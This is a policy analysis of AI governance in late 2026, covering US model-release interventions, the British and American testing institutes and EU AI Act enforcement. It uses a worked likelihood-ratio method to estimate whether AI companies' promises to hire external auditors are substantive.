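In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing, which would have legally required authority from Congress, according to the legal publication Just Security. Under the coding method used for the White House accord, the policy would be rated as weak because a company could decline without penalty.

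On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Export controls restrict what foreigners may obtain, and the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone, presumably because it could not check every customer's nationality, and restored them on 1 July.

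Next, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). It objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default" but complied.

Ceremonial policies are usually strict on paper and loose in practice. This one is the reverse, because the administration published a voluntary policy and then held back models from two of the leading labs within a month. Meyer and Rowan's logic still applies. The White House had made opposition to AI regulation a cornerstone of its agenda, as Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter points out. A text that disclaims licensing keeps the approval of people who dislike regulation, while officials worried about a particular model intervene anyway. Anyone who reads only the text will underestimate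 how much power the government uses, just as a reader of an ambitious safety framework may overestimate what a company does.

These interventions don't show that the administration has a substantive safety policy. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the first one "arbitrary" and suggested that the administration was punishing Anthropic for their dispute over military use. The restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later are evidence against that motive, because they suggest a general practice. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) drew that conclusion at the time. But officials may have had different motives in the two cases. Anthropic had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, so the objection is to how the government intervened.

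Published criteria would help settle the question. If the framework set a danger threshold and both models had crossed it, retaliation would look much less likely. The administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework, according to Allen (2026) in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. In November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information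 on AI Testing Framework*.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of the exact cyberattacks that officials test for could help an attacker or let a company train its model to pass. That does not justify hiding the definition of a covered model, the name of the office that decides or the route for an appeal. Until the text is published, outsiders cannot measure whether the companies or the government comply with it. The best substitute is a log of interventions that records each model, the legal authority cited, the reason given and the length of the delay. If similar models get similar treatment, the decisions probably follow a rule.

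### Testing institutes in Britain and the United States

Conner's question about sharing models with other governments matters most to the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models that companies agree to give it. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

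The British government committed £100 million to the taskforce that became its institute, while Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American one in its 2024 budget. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. The American one started much smaller and lost its first director after a year. Both governments had announced their institutes around the same summit in November 2023, so an outsider comparing the speeches would have missed that Britain had committed roughly twelve times as much money.

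Both institutes have depended on agreements with companies for access. In late 2024 they jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before or around release and published the results. Those reports were good evidence of real work. But neither institute could block a release, and a company that disliked a finding could in principle have stopped cooperating.

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. The tests were detailed, but the conclusion suited the government that paid for them. The British institute's account of its July 2026 test is more persuasive evidence of independence, because it embarrassed both the institute and a company whose cooperation it needs.

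The United States now has more leverage than Britain, because a company that has seen the Commerce Department withdraw a rival's models is unlikely to refuse a request for testing, but Britain has the better public record. The most informative next step for CAISI would be to publish a critical report on an American model before the company has fixed the problem or withdrawn the model.

### Europe's obligations and the power to enforce them

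The EU AI Act puts duties and penalties in writing. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

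The Act delayed enforcement by a year, so the European Commission, through its AI Office, has only been able to fine the developers of these models since 2 August 2026. It can also demand information, evaluate models itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, far more than California could impose for a single violation.

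News of a delay to the AI Act may concern only some of its articles, so readers should check which ones. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to as late as December 2027 or August 2028. The proposal did not suspend the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models.

Signatures are also a poor measure of compliance, because companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the Commission's code of practice, and those that sign can still break the Act. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet the Act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

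By December 2026 the AI Office had held its enforcement powers for only four months, and European competition and privacy cases often take years, so a lack of fines would be weak evidence of its intentions. Earlier signs would be a formal demand for a company's test results, or an evaluation by the office's own experts. Such evaluations depend on recruitment, because an official who can't judge a model's safety tests can only check that the company submitted them. A fine for a missing document would show that the office is willing to act, but an order to fix or withdraw a dangerous model would be a much better test.

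## Weighing the signals together

The evidence about a commitment is usually mixed. Anthropic gave up Pentagon work to keep its limits on military use, for example, but it also weakened its pledge to pause. It is better to weight each sign and combine them in a way that other people can check, because a simple count of good and bad signs would treat a signature and a cancelled release as equal.

### Which signals deserve the most weight

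A signal deserves more weight if a company that only wants approval would struggle to produce it and it bears directly on decisions about training and release. The table ranks signals on both grounds, strongest first. A "false alarm" is an innocent reason a serious organization might fail the test.

| Signal | Where to find it | What a ceremonial adopter would show | Usual false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
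| A safety finding stopped or changed a release | Risk reports, evaluators' accounts | A late model relabelled as a safety delay | No model has failed a test yet |
| An outsider can fine the company or stop a model | Laws, court records | A power that nobody uses | The law is new, or companies obey it |
| An inspector sees internal records and can publish | The contract, published reviews | A review of documents the company picked | Redactions that protect real secrets |
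| Someone other than the chief executive can block a release | Company charter, safety framework | A committee that only advises | The chief executive decides alone but listens |
| The company kept a rule when it became inconvenient | Old versions of the framework | A rewrite just before the rule applied | The company fixed a badly drawn threshold |
| Safety work gets money, computing power and staff | Yearly figures in the same units | Existing work under a new label | A team merged into other departments |
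| The company publishes its own failures | Incident reports, failure rates | Only trivial flaws | The most candid company looks the worst |
| It kept similar promises before | Scorecards, dated lists of promises | A record of easy promises | Silence about security |
| The promise has a date and a named actor | The announcement | Dates only for setting things up | The science is unsettled |
| The company signed a pledge or published a policy | Its website | The same thing | It does the work but declined to sign |

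This order is a judgement, and particular facts can change it. For instance, a veto that nobody has used in five years may be weaker evidence to an outsider than a safety budget that grows every year. The signals near the top are also the rarest, so most assessments will depend heavily on those in the middle of the table.

### From a base rate to a probability

The calculation starts from a base rate of 60 percent, because 12 of the 20 companies that promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework had done so by late 2025. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 60 percent chance gives odds of 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5.

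Each new observation multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if the commitment is substantive than if it is ceremonial. The method also works for narrower questions, such as whether a company will meet a deadline. Suppose another company promises a framework and puts a named executive in charge of writing it. If 80 percent of companies that go on to publish would have named an executive, and 40 percent of those that don't publish would have, the ratio is 2 and the odds rise from 1.5 to 3. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability, which here is 3 ÷ 4, or 75 percent.

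A ratio below 1 lowers the estimate, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. Most press releases should get a ratio close to 1, since both kinds of company issue them.

The ratios can be multiplied together only if the observations are independent, meaning that once we know which kind of company we are dealing with, one observation doesn't make another more likely. The ratios are also mostly guesses, because nobody has measured them for AI companies. Writing them down is still useful, because two people who disagree about a company can find out which ratio they disagree about.

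### Will the auditors be hired, and will they matter?

The promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December raises two questions: whether a company hires one and whether the audit can affect a release.

Two of the six companies have nearly settled the hiring question. Anthropic announced in October that it was working with METR, Accenture and SecureBio. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November and said they met its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026) called that claim plausible in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. According to Mascellino, the accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so these agreements probably count.

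Meta is another example, assuming it had not signed a contract by 5 December. The closest precedent is the 2023 promise of external red-teaming. Half of the 16 companies had published evidence of it, so the starting odds are 1. Meta was among that half, but the standard was low, so this is only a slight reason to start higher.

Meta then agreed to a date. A company that meant to hire an auditor would almost certainly agree, but one that didn't might agree too, because refusing would annoy the White House and missing the date carries no known penalty. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the White House said only that the companies "will aim" to meet the commitments. A ratio of 2 seems reasonable. Two rivals had evaluators weeks before the deadline, which suggests that the promise is easy to keep and might justify a ratio of 3. The odds become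 6 to 1, or 86 percent.

Here, an audit can affect a release if someone with authority over the release has to consider the auditor's findings first. This condition needs a different base rate, and the nearest precedent is the 2023 promise to empower trust and safety teams. Wang and colleagues found evidence of this at only two of the 16 companies, Google and Inflection, which had built safety assessments into their pre-launch steps. The odds are therefore 2 to 14, or about 0.14.

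The accord sends auditors' reports to a board committee. Serious drafters would probably include this, but drafters who wanted only the appearance of oversight might too, so the assumed ratio is 2. The accord doesn't require companies to finish an audit before releasing a model, and that omission gets a ratio of 0.5. The two ratios cancel out, so the probability that the drafters were serious stays at about 13 percent.

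Every ratio in this table is an assumption, and so is the choice of precedents.

| | Cautious | Middle | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring: starting odds | 0.6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| × Meta agreed to a date | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |
| × Two rivals already had evaluators | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |
| **Chance that Meta hires in time** | **52%** | **86%** | **96%** |
| Influence: starting odds | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| × Reports go to a board committee | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |
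| × No duty to finish before a release | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Chance of influence, if hired** | **5%** | **13%** | **38%** |
| **Chance of both** | **3%** | **11%** | **36%** |

The cautious and generous starting odds for hiring come from fulfilment rates of 38 and 60 percent for the Seoul promise. The generous odds for influence are based only on the five companies that later signed the accord. One of those five had shown that it empowered its safety team.

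The estimates vary widely, but even the generous one puts the chance of an influential audit below 50 percent. Replacing any single middle assumption about influence with its generous version raises the middle estimate to at most 20 percent. A headline on 1 January announcing that Meta had hired an auditor would probably be true, but readers could infer little from it about whether the auditor had any influence.

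The same method gives different answers for other companies. If we assign a ratio of 3 to METR's employee-like access to Anthropic, the chance that an audit can affect one of Anthropic's releases rises to 30 percent. Altman had also promised "employee level" access at OpenAI, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). A ratio of 1.5 would put the chance at OpenAI at 18 percent.

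According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so an audit is less likely to prevent harm than to be able to affect a release.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The December deadlines show how one source can look like several. Stan says that Semafor reported them first, citing a Trump administration official, and that the White House published them later that evening. Political Wire then quoted Semafor, Faisal credited it, and Stan drew on both Semafor and the White House.

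These five confirmations all depend on the administration's account, so together they should count as one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the probability from 50 percent to 67. Treating them as independent, each with a ratio of 2, would multiply the odds by 32 and raise the probability to 97 percent. The confirmations are also much better evidence that the deadlines exist than that anyone will meet them.

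Company announcements cause the same problem. If one blog post announces a safety team, an auditor and a roadmap, all three signals rest mainly on the company's word. An outsider can check how much other evidence there is by assuming the post is misleading and discounting everything that depends on it. A contract that the auditor confirms separately would still count.

Old work can also look like new evidence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that companies were already taking some of the accord's steps or had promised them before. If a company's safety team already helped its score on the 2023 commitments, renaming the team in December should not raise the estimate again.

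### What silence is worth

A company doesn't have to name its auditor, but silence through January would be some evidence that it has none. Suppose 70 percent of companies that hire an auditor would name it by 31 January. The other 30 percent would say nothing, and so would every company that hadn't hired one. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.3, which reduces the odds that Meta has hired an auditor from 6 to 1.8, and the probability from 86 to 64 percent.

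Silence about security should count for less. In the study of the 2023 commitments, Wang and colleagues credited only Anthropic with evidence of an insider threat programme, which looks for staff who might steal or sabotage a model. It is hard to believe that Google and Microsoft had none. If only one in five companies with such a programme would describe it in public, silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 and lowers a 50 percent chance that a company has one to only 44 percent.

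Companies can abuse the allowance for security secrets by calling anything embarrassing a security matter. An auditor's name, for example, would not help an attacker, so security does not justify withholding it. When a safeguard's details do need to stay secret, an inspector can confirm that it exists and works without revealing them.

### How signals wear out

Once observers reward a sign of seriousness, organizations learn to produce it. Suppose 80 percent of serious companies and 20 percent of ceremonial ones would name an independent auditor today. The ratio is 4, so seeing the name raises an even chance that a company is serious to 80 percent. If investors and journalists then start asking every company for a name, the shares might rise to 95 and 80 percent, even if no company lies. The ratio would fall to about 1.2, and seeing the name would raise an even chance only to 54 percent.

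The phrase "embedded evaluators" may already be becoming less informative. After Anthropic pledged to admit outside evaluators with employee-level access, Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors in November but concluded that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI didn't mention the pledge in its announcement. It describes the arrangement as a first phase, and starting small is reasonable. But both companies can now advertise embedded evaluators, so outsiders have to ask what those evaluators can see.

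Safety delays could also become a less reliable signal. The day before the accord's signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman then said that pacing progress "includes sometimes not training a model", according to Rugaber and colleagues. This may be genuine restraint, but if delays win praise, a company whose model is late for ordinary reasons will be tempted to call it a safety delay.

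One countermeasure is to rotate the questions. An assessor could keep a few each year for comparison and change the rest, announcing the new ones only after the period they cover. The assessor might ask one year who can waive a safeguard, and the next year ask for every waiver granted. Companies could fairly object to being graded on standards they had never seen, so the questions should cover only what the companies have already promised.

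An inspector can also check a random sample of a company's safety decisions, such as closing an incident or granting an exception. Suppose the company made 100 of these decisions in a year and mishandled 20. An inspector who examined ten at random would have about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one mishandled case. The company could defeat this check by leaving bad cases off the list, so the inspector should draw the sample from system logs that managers can't edit. Major releases are few enough that the inspector can check all of them.

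### What to look for by 31 January 2027

The next eight weeks should produce evidence on both questions. A signed contract, confirmed by the auditor, would settle whether a company had hired an auditor. The table shows how other observations might change the middle estimate for influence, 13 percent, again using assumed ratios.

| Observation | Ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The company promises to wait for the auditor's findings before each major release | 8 | 53% |
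| Its internal standards name a result that would hold back a model | 5 | 42% |
| The board committee meets and discloses a change it ordered | 4 | 36% |
| The company publishes the auditor's name and scope, with no link to releases | 1.5 | 18% |
| It releases a major model before the auditor has reported | 0.7 | 9% |
| The contract lets the company choose what the auditor sees | 0.3 | 4% |

Each row starts again from 13 percent. If several of these facts come from one announcement, they should share a single ratio. An early release lowers the estimate only slightly, because an auditor hired in late December could hardly finish by the end of January.

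The internal standards due on 31 January may be the most useful of these documents, if the companies publish them. Faisal points out that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the new controls are supposed to monitor, or set a date for fully implementing the safeguards. Standards that did both would give the auditors something definite to check. If they also required the company to hold back a model that failed, the auditors' findings could affect a release.
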